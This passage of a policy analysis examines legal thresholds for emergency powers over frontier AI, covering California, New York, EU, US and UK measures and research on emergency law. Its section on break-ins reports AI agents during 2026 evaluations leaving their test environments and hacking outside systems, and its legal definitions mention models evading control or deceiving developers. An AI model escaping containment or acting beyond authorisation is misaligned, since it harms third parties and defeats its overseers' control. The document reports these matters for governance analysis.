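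Safeguards on commercial models also offer less protection if attackers can soon get similar abilities elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. In AISI's 2025 tests, these models were six to ten months behind the best commercial ones at cyber tasks, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI cautions that this does not show whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

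Results from other tests are more mixed. The security company Irregular had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, "Elite", which suggests that models that do well in a simulation can still fail against real systems.

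Cooling Tower may be the most important of these tests for emergency law because it involves industrial control systems, which run physical machinery. An attack on a real system could damage equipment and injure people, which would bring it much closer to armed force than the data thefts of 2026. No such AI-enabled attack appears to have happened yet, and a simulation cannot show whether an attacker would get past a plant's mechanical safety devices.

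These abilities are improving quickly. AISI estimates the length of the longest tasks that AI models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November 2025 estimate, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models have since exceeded that trend. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

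### Break-ins without a hostile human

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. They mostly got in by basic means, according to Martin. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters reported in December that the European Commission was planning to formally investigate both companies.

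One of the targets was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In a post about its next models, OpenAI mentioned the exploitation of Hugging Face and stressed that Astra, which it had not yet released, was not involved. OpenAI also said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

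Government testers have had similar problems. AISI published an incident report on an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during a routine cyber evaluation. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. AISI also found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software supply chains (the shared components that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

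None of these incidents appears to have caused deaths, physical damage or the loss of an essential service. They matter because nobody had chosen the outside systems as targets, so it is hard to apply a trigger that requires an attacker. The cause may be easier to identify than in an ordinary hack, because the company running the test should have records of what its model did. But a government would depend on that company to notice the problem and report it promptly. According to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026), NIST (the US standards institute), CISA and the National Security Agency published ten practices in October for handling and reporting such incidents, but they are voluntary.

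## What powers over frontier AI exist or are proposed, and what triggers them?

Most laws on frontier AI specify when developers must report harm, and few let a government stop a system. The European Commission can demand that a company withdraw a model. The US government has used export controls and procurement law against one developer without declaring an emergency. Proposals in Washington and London would create more direct powers. None of these rules, in force or proposed, has an existential threshold. The lowest numerical thresholds are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

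### Duties to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, came into force in January 2026. Its central term is "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

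- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- evade the control of its developer or user
- carry out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight

The oversight condition probably excludes most of the autumn 2026 attacks, because people still supervised them. Even a very destructive attack might not count if a criminal was directing the model throughout. Officials also can't add up many small attacks, as NATO might, because of the words "single incident".

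Developers must report any "critical safety incident". This includes harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures even one person, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

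New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but amendments in 2026 adopted California's figure of more than 50 and kept the $1 billion threshold for damage. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred.

The EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold for reports. A "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

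- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough to require a report, and the word "indirectly" covers a patient who dies because a pharmacy's payment system has failed. The "irreversible" condition fits cyber attacks poorly because engineers can eventually reverse most blackouts, but a long blackout would usually cause deaths or other listed harm. Developers of the most capable models must report such incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and fifteen for most other harm.

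These duties give officials information they might need in an emergency, but SB 53 does not authorize the office that receives the reports to order a developer to switch off its model. California would have to rely on its general law to issue such an order.

### The European power to withdraw a model

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict the market availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has had the power to enforce these requests since 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

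The article sets a more detailed trigger for risk reduction, a mild measure, than for withdrawal, the strongest one. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk at EU level. For a withdrawal, the article requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". EU law also requires proportionality, so the Commission would probably want at least as much evidence for a withdrawal. But a developer cannot tell from the article how much harm would justify one.

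The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. A scientific panel can prompt an evaluation by warning of a concrete risk. Before making a request, the Commission may hold talks with the provider, and it may accept binding commitments instead. It doesn't need a court's permission to make a request, and Article 93 sets no time limit on the measure requested. The EU's courts can review the Commission's decisions afterwards, and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

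A withdrawal would protect European customers from a dangerous product, but the developer could keep running the model in an American data centre for its own research or for customers elsewhere. Withdrawal would also have little effect on criminals who had already downloaded an open-weight model.

### Does an escaped agent count as research?

The Commission may have no power under the AI Act over some of the AI agents that left their test environments in 2026. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, and the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes these agents as powerful, unreleased models. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the tests in question, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). By mid-October the Commission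 had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world, but nobody intended these break-ins. The companies can therefore argue that they were still running laboratory tests and that the exemption applies.

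The Commission can argue that the AI Act applies to some risks before release, because Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. That wording would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The argument is strongest if the escaped agent ran on a model already on sale in Europe, and weaker if the company had never released the model. If the lawyers who favour a broad exemption are right, the Commission could not use the AI Act against an unreleased model that had broken into other companies' systems, even though it could withdraw a released model that had harmed nobody.

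### The bill that Anthropic circulated

Anthropic drafted a US federal bill and circulated it in Congress, and Politico published the text on 16 October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control.

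Under Anthropic's proposed AI bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to suspend a model, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an independent evaluator had found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

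Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would supply much of the evidence, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI points out that the draft has no licensing requirements, and he expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

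Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it in use. He also thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model. The draft would prevent state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and would override state laws on disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting.

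Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and courts should guard against its abuse. He wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical dangers, and accepts that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He called the wording on state law "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) had wanted any override of state law to be narrow, with ambiguities resolved in favour of the states.

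Cimino's comparison with workplace safety suggests how such a procedure could work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, notes that under the workplace law a court can issue a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. Such an order can last at most five days, after which the employer has to be heard. Mowshowitz would go further and let the government take a model down before going to court, because some AI disasters could never be undone. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would keep running until the judge decided, even if that took a week.

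Cimino defended the figures of 50 people and $1 billion by saying that they come directly from California law. But SB 53 uses them to define which risks developers must plan for and which harm they must report, while Anthropic's draft uses them to set when the government may act, and also requires the danger to be imminent. A threshold that is reasonable for a reporting duty may be too high for a power meant to prevent the harm. Cimino conceded that it is "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

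### The FRONTIER Act

Critics compared Anthropic's draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July. The bill grew out of a discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had led her to support the bill.

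The June draft mostly dealt with duties. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and that states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. The draft also required developers to report safety incidents, and set penalties of up to $1 million per day. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk largely matched those in recent state laws. The draft covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and added a revenue threshold for developers.

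The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both have outside evaluators assess developers for catastrophic risk, and both would override state laws on frontier AI. Unlike Anthropic's draft, the act sets standards for the evaluators and does not prevent states from suspending a dangerous model. Hashim prefers the act for these reasons, though he thinks Anthropic's draft deals better with company security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research.

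A safety group complained in June that the House draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By October, after incidents over the summer, other advocates were citing the draft's successor as the stronger bill but still wanted further measures.

### Amodei's plan

Six weeks after the draft leaked, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much broader powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. In June, he had called for the government to be able to block dangerous deployments (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

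Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for risks involving biology, cyber attacks, loss of control and national security. The government could then stop a company from training or releasing a model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Amodei wants a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions. A qualified agency would also hold back models that reached certain capabilities without safety and security measures to match. Parekh describes this as close to a licence to train, because the agency could act even when no risk was imminent.

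The speed limit would apply even if no one had found a danger. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

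These rules would apply all the time, so most of them are ordinary regulation rather than emergency measures. They would let an agency act before an incident, when there is still time to test a model and hear from the developer. Amodei still considers a halt to all AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

His plan doesn't specify which capabilities would trigger a block or how much evidence the agency would need. OpenAI's proposal for federal rules has a similar gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that although the proposal presents its obligations as a list, they form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. For instance, a capability threshold can't be used until someone has a test that reliably shows when a model has crossed it.

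The essay also differs from Anthropic's draft bill in how it treats state law. Amodei says federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed. Cimino said in October that the company was still working out whether and how to turn ideas from Amodei's first essay on pacing into legislation, which partly explains the gap between the essay and the bill.

### Sacks's case against approval rules

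David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He means that large companies would help write rules that start-ups cannot afford to follow. He argues that the costs are fixed and that big labs can absorb them, especially when they sell a single family of models. He thinks the plan does not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

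Safety advocates answer that smaller models are dangerous too, particularly those that anyone can download and strip of most safeguards. This is a good reason to worry about such models, but the rules would still cost just as much. Lawmakers could reduce the cost by exempting small developers, as the June House draft did with its revenue and computing thresholds. That would exempt most custom models, but also some of the downloadable ones that worry the advocates, so no single size limit can satisfy both sides.

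Sacks prefers product liability to making AI companies seek approval, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. People harmed by a product would sue, and developers would take care to avoid paying. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and says complying with the rules should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability alone is not enough. Courts usually award damages after the harm is done, and no developer could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

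Sacks also doubts the danger itself. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). A leaked draft of a presidential order had called the catastrophic risk in SB 53 a "purely speculative suspicion", according to *Here's the Draft Trump Executive Order on AI*. The break-ins of 2026 weaken that criticism because models did get out of their developers' control, but the harm fell far short of 50 deaths.

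### Last-resort powers in Britain

British proposals for last-resort powers would let ministers act against a dangerous model or the data centre that runs it. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would provide some of these powers. It would regulate the cybersecurity of large data centres and let a minister give directions to regulated companies for national security reasons. The directions would have to be necessary and proportionate, and companies could challenge them by judicial review.

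This power is mainly for protecting a company's computer systems from attack. It would be poorly suited to the case a last-resort power would need to cover, in which the systems are secure but a model running on them is attacking others.

A data centre is easier to control than software because it has a fixed location and depends on a power supply. But it may also run services for hospitals and banks, so switching it off could cause the kind of disruption emergency law is meant to prevent. Copies of the model abroad would also keep running. Ministers would need to know which machines were running the model, and the quickest way to find out would be to ask the developer.

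Prime Minister Andy Burnham is seeking a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### Two American orders without an emergency

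The US government has already forced two AI models off the market without a special law or a declared emergency. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a licence to distribute its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models "to all destinations worldwide", or to share them with people who are not US citizens. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* quotes the letter and Anthropic's response that it had to disable the models for all its customers to comply.

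Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export control laws to restrict the mere use of a model. Those laws had governed transfers of sensitive technology. According to the Cato Institute, the government gave no public explanation. It did not have to show that deaths were likely or persuade a judge first. Courts also have limited power to review the decision later, because Congress has exempted export control decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Companies can still argue that a decision is unconstitutional.

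Mowshowitz sees this as evidence that the government can already take a model down before debating whether it should, but only in a "terrible ad hoc fashion" that damaged relations with allies. He would prefer a formal mechanism that developers could quickly challenge in court. The episode also weakens the case for a very demanding court test like the one in Anthropic's draft. Cimino says the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place, so a government that expected to lose in court might use those instead.

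The Pentagon used a different power when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Supply-chain law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts. One of the statutes defines the risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system. No emergency has to exist, but the defence secretary must find in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

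Courts have reached conflicting conclusions about two parallel designations made under different laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court for Northern California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two to one.

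On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The two courts ruled on different designations, so one can be unlawful while the other remains in force.

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Emergency measures would depend on that ability, because a developer can follow an order to restrict a model or switch it off only if it still controls the model. If developers lose contracts for keeping this control, they have a reason to give it up.

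### How far the thresholds are from existential

An incident could meet any of the numerical thresholds without endangering a state. A chemical plant explosion that killed 60 people would exceed the figure in both SB 53 and Anthropic's draft. The Binance theft of October 2026 was six times the dollar figure, but it would count under SB 53 only if a frontier model had materially contributed and acted without meaningful human oversight. An attack that paralysed parliament and the courts could threaten the state without reaching either figure.

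The other powers depend on systemic risk, national security or a model's capabilities, any of which can justify action long before a state is in danger. Anthropic's draft is closest to the German rule in requiring an imminent danger, but a court rather than parliament would decide whether that danger existed.

| Power to stop or restrict | Trigger | Decider | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
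| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission, which can evaluate the model | No fixed limit | EU courts, afterwards |
| Anthropic's draft bill (proposed) | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Federal court, on the Commerce Department's evidence | As the court orders | A judge decides before the measure takes effect |
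| Amodei's plan (proposed) | Dangerous test results, or capabilities without matching safeguards; a new model for the speed limit | Government agency, using its own tests or those of licensed evaluators | 60 to 90 days for the speed limit; otherwise open | A defined administrative process, not yet worked out |
| US export controls (used in June 2026) | The government requires a licence for a sensitive technology | Commerce Department | No fixed limit | Mainly constitutional claims |
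| US supply-chain designation (in dispute) | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security | Defence secretary, in writing | No fixed limit | Federal courts, with conflicting results so far |

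## Should emergency measures over AI wait for a threat to the state's existence?

A threat to the state's existence is too high a threshold for a short order that restricts a single AI system. Such an order does far less damage than a state of defence if it proves needless, and it may have to come early to do any good. People who want a high threshold are right to worry that governments abuse emergency powers. But on the available evidence, limiting the powers themselves seems to prevent more abuse than making an emergency hard to declare.

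No current law or bill on AI requires a threat to the state's existence before emergency measures can be used, so the case for such a threshold has to rely on how governments have used emergency powers in other crises.

### Abuse, habit and ordinary crime

Most incidents come nowhere near threatening a state's existence. If a government had to show such a threat, it could not use a stolen database or an embarrassing outage as an excuse to take control of AI companies. Its opponents could point out that parliament was sitting, the courts were open and people were being paid as usual.

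Requiring a threat to the state's existence protects least against abuse of emergency powers in a real crisis. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *State of Emergency*, describe how President Erdoğan declared an emergency in Turkey after the failed coup of July 2016. He detained thousands of people without trial, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and changed the constitution to strengthen his own office. A coup attempt comes about as close to threatening a state's existence as any event short of invasion, so this requirement would hardly have prevented these measures.

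Emergency powers also tend to outlast the reason for them. France declared an emergency after the Paris terrorist attacks of 2015. President Macron later ended it but kept the additional powers, which became the "new normal", according to Securing Europe, a research project at Utrecht University. If a country meets the threshold only once in a generation, if ever, officials have little chance to get used to governing this way. However, in *Contracting for Catastrophe*, Voigt reports that the share of countries with an emergency constitution rose from about 70 per cent after the Second World War to about 90 per cent by 2000, and that constitutions list ever more grounds for using emergency powers.

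A high threshold also keeps ordinary crime within ordinary law. A gang that uses an AI agent to extort money from a hospital is still committing extortion, and the police can get warrants and bring the suspects before a judge. As von Lewinski points out, Germany treats terrorism this way and increasingly does the same with cyber attacks, though its police and security apparatus has grown as a result. If using AI were enough to make a crime an emergency, much ordinary crime would soon qualify, because criminals use the same tools as everyone else.

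### What makes governments declare emergencies

Bjørnskov and Voigt, who have tested how emergency rules work in practice, score constitutions on six criteria grouped into two scales. One measures how easily a government can declare an emergency, based on who declares it, who must approve it and how many grounds the constitution allows. The other measures the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property and censoring the media.

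*Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that making emergencies easier to declare led to more declarations after natural disasters, but not after political turmoil. An AI incident could resemble either, since an escaped agent is more like an accident and a sabotage campaign is more like political violence. Countries with no emergency provisions in their constitutions declared emergencies more often than countries with them, which suggests that even imperfect rules are better than none. *Terrorism and Emergency Constitutions in the Muslim World* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022), however, found that governments there used emergency provisions more when declaring an emergency was easy, and that repression after terrorism was more likely to increase where the constitution gave the government more discretion.

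The COVID-19 pandemic made governments' use of emergency powers unusually easy to compare, because almost every government faced the same danger within weeks. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, found that governments were more likely to declare one the more power they stood to gain, but how difficult it was to declare one made no clear difference. They conclude that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant, but their estimates show that more infections also made a declaration more likely.

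Governments that could already rule by decree had less need to declare an emergency. Among democracies whose constitutions offered few emergency powers, 79 per cent of those with weak decree powers declared an emergency, compared with 41 per cent of those with strong decree powers. A very high threshold for emergency AI measures could likewise lead governments to use other powers instead, such as the export controls that the US used in June 2026.

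Greater emergency powers do not seem to make governments better at handling disasters. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, compared natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, allowing for the number of people affected. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers. In their main estimate, an increase of one standard deviation in those powers was associated with about 16 per cent more deaths. They suspect that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. However, the link was not significantly different when a government had declared an emergency, so the cause may be something else about countries with such constitutions.

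The findings on terrorism are similar and just as hard to interpret. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) found that across 79 countries, emergencies generally brought more repression, and countries already under one were more likely to suffer further attacks. The link with further attacks may arise simply because governments keep emergencies in force where they expect more attacks.

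Governments also break the rules for declaring emergencies. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classed 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful. Declarations were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber had to approve them, perhaps because some governments ignored a requirement they could not meet. *Much Ado about Nothing?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2025) found that terrorist attacks themselves, rather than legislation or constitutional constraints, drove governments' responses.

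None of these studies isolates the effect of requiring a threat to the state's existence, because the scale counts the grounds for declaring an emergency but doesn't measure how grave each one must be. Still, the size of the emergency powers predicts trouble more consistently than the ease of declaring an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt also report in their book that countries take longer to return to normal after an emergency if the executive had more power to gain from it.

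### Ackerman's short emergencies

The American constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman shares the fear of abuse but rejects the idea that emergency powers against terrorism should require a threat to the state's existence. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman 2004) argues that even an attack that devastated Washington or New York would not put al-Qaeda in power, and that the surviving authorities would rebuild. Ackerman worries less about the government being too weak at first than about it being too strong in the long run.

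An existential threshold can even encourage excessive powers. Nobody knows in advance which powers a state will need when it is fighting for survival, so any limit on them looks reckless. Article 16 of the French constitution reflects this reasoning and lets the president take whatever measures the circumstances require. Germany's constitution combines an existential threshold with firm limits, but lawmakers who borrowed the threshold for AI might not borrow the limits.

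Ackerman would allow emergencies over lesser dangers but make them hard to prolong. The executive could act alone for a week, or for two if the legislature was not in session. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Each further two months would need a larger majority: 60 per cent, then 70, then 80 once the emergency had lasted six or seven months. South Africa already requires 60 per cent for later renewals.

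He would also give opposition parties the majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with access to all documents, so that the government could not win votes by hiding its mistakes. He wants different rules for different emergencies, as in Canada, where Parliament must renew a public order emergency every 30 days but a war emergency only every 120.

Ackerman's trigger for emergency powers would be an actual attack. Security services always describe threats as serious and keep the evidence secret, so politicians could claim a "clear and present danger" almost whenever they liked, whereas everyone can see a large attack. Some colleagues suggested requiring a fixed number of deaths, such as a thousand, but Ackerman preferred to rely on political judgement. Under his formula, the attack must kill large numbers of civilians in a way that threatens more large attacks. He concedes that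 once such powers exist, officials will be tempted to use them for "middling crises".

His proposal only partly suits AI. He wants emergency measures to reassure a frightened public, and he is mainly thinking of detaining suspects. An order against an AI system does not detain anyone, and it fails if it calms the public without stopping the system. A government that acted mainly to reassure people might switch off the best-known model and leave the dangerous one running. The time limits and the opposition's access to information do not depend on the aim of reassurance and would work just as well for AI.

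### Can a law define the emergency in advance?

Any threshold assumes that lawmakers can describe an emergency before it happens. Carl Schmitt, a German constitutional lawyer who sided with the Nazis after 1933, denied that they can. In *Political Theology* (1922, translated by Schwab), he wrote that the precise details of an emergency "cannot be anticipated". At best, lawmakers could describe it as something like "a danger to the existence of the state" and specify who should act. For Schmitt, the sovereign was whoever decided that there was an emergency and what to do about it.

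This is awkward for supporters of an existential threshold, because Schmitt used almost the same words to illustrate how little the law can settle. He was also right that emergencies bring surprises. During the Hamburg flood of 1962, Helmut Schmidt, later federal chancellor, called in the armed forces even though the Basic Law then forbade their use inside the country. Von Lewinski cites this as evidence that emergency rules are never complete.

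But Schmitt's conclusion goes much further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* points out that the law can set conditions for declaring an emergency and limits on the response. It can also name someone to settle doubtful cases without placing that person above the law. Many Western democracies have a legal order even though nobody in them can suspend the whole of it. Germany responded to the Hamburg problem by amending the Basic Law, which now allows soldiers to help after a disaster.

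A law on AI could list harms whatever their cause, as the UK's Civil Contingencies Act does, so lawmakers do not have to predict how an AI incident will happen. A government can also make a company switch off a model without suspending the legal order. Schmitt's argument is more useful as a warning against relying on a law's wording alone, since somebody will have to apply it to a case nobody foresaw.

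### What waiting could cost

Some AI-enabled attacks now succeed within hours. If ministers had to wait until hospitals and power stations were failing across the country, the attackers might finish before any order to restrict the AI model they used. Some harm also can't be undone. Once someone has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, no order to the developer can bring them back.

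A defender of the existential threshold could reply that it also covers imminent dangers, but evidence about an AI system will rarely meet the German standard of near-certainty. Officials may know that a model broke into a simulated network or attacked one company. They would then know what the model can do, but not whether it will soon do something far worse.

Many small attacks can also cause great harm without any of them crossing the threshold. Suppose criminals use one model to break into 5,000 small companies, each of which loses €100,000. The total loss is €500 million, but each break-in is a police matter, and even together they do not endanger the state. The combined loss strengthens the case for an emergency order only if the attacks depend on a system that someone can still restrict, which excludes open-weight models the criminals have already downloaded.

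### Attacks without an attacker

The German rule assumes an attacker. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test, as some did in the summer of 2026, and disables several hospitals' computers. The developer meant no harm, no foreign state is involved, and there is no enemy to deter or negotiate with. Lawyers would struggle to call this an armed attack even if the damage became catastrophic.

Officials could learn from the developer's records what its agent had done, but they would also need to know whether the agent was still running, which passwords it had obtained and whether copies existed elsewhere. A suitable trigger for emergency measures would therefore depend on what the system is doing and whether it can continue. Officials could determine blame later.

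Ackerman distinguishes between relief, which deals with the present disaster, and prevention, which is meant to stop the next attack. Relief is less open to political abuse because officials have no reason to treat the people it affects as enemies. Stopping a runaway agent is much like relief, but governments can come to see a developer as an opponent, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

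### How sure must a government be?

Suspending a model for a week changes far less than a state of defence does. It can still hurt hospitals, businesses and researchers that rely on the model, but most of them can start using it again afterwards.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of acting needlessly and G the net gain from acting if the danger is real. Acting is worthwhile when the expected gain, p × G, is larger than the expected cost, (1 − p) × C. Rearranging this gives:

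p > C / (C + G)

The table applies the formula to a mildly disruptive measure, such as a brief restriction on one model, and a highly disruptive one, such as a long shutdown of several. The numbers are illustrative, and C and G can be in any unit but must use the same one.

| Measure | Cost if needless (C) | Net gain if the danger is real (G) | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, taken early | 10 | 1,000 | about 1% |
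| Expensive, taken early | 500 | 1,000 | about 33% |
| Cheap, taken late | 10 | 100 | about 9% |
| Expensive, taken late | 500 | 100 | about 83% |

Delay makes both measures less useful, because there is less left to save, so the government needs better evidence to justify them.

Waiting can still be sensible, since investigators may learn whether the danger is real. Suppose they would know for certain by the time the gain from acting had fallen from 1,000 to 100. Acting now is then better than waiting if p is greater than C / (C + 1,000 − 100), which is about 1 per cent for the measure with the lower C and 36 per cent for the one with the higher C. The case for acting on weak evidence therefore depends on how much of the gain would be lost by waiting. If none would be lost, the government should always wait for certainty, however terrible the danger.

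Under the formula, requiring near-certainty, such as a probability of 95 per cent, is reasonable if acting needlessly does 19 times as much harm as acting correctly does good. Such a ratio is conceivable for a measure that could damage democracy, but hardly for a one-week restriction on a single model.

### What the formula leaves out

In practice, a security agency cannot reliably tell a danger of 0.1 per cent from one of 5 per cent, yet the less burdensome measure is worthwhile only at the higher probability. Very high stakes make this problem worse. If the possible gain were 1,000,000, even the more burdensome measure would be worthwhile at 0.05 per cent, so officials could justify almost anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Under the German rule, the government must establish a threat to the state's existence before it can act, whereas under the formula the same threat justifies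 acting on very little evidence.

The calculation also assumes that whoever makes it wants to prevent harm. A minister might instead want to punish a company for criticising the government, or to help one of its competitors. If the risk of such misuse raised C from 10 to 110, the required probability would rise from about 1 per cent to about 10 per cent.

Emergency powers over AI systems could also let governments control what people read and write, and emergency powers have a mixed record on press freedom. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that in the first months of the pandemic, 52 per cent of autocracies with large emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 16 per cent of those with small ones. They found no clear difference among democracies.

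Repeated false alarms also do harm. If a government issued 100 orders, each with a 1 per cent chance of being necessary, it should expect about 99 to be needless. If each needless order did 10 units of harm, the total would be 990, against a gain of 1,000 from the one necessary order, so the government would roughly break even. But companies that had lost customers for no reason might become slower to report incidents, and the government depends on their reports.

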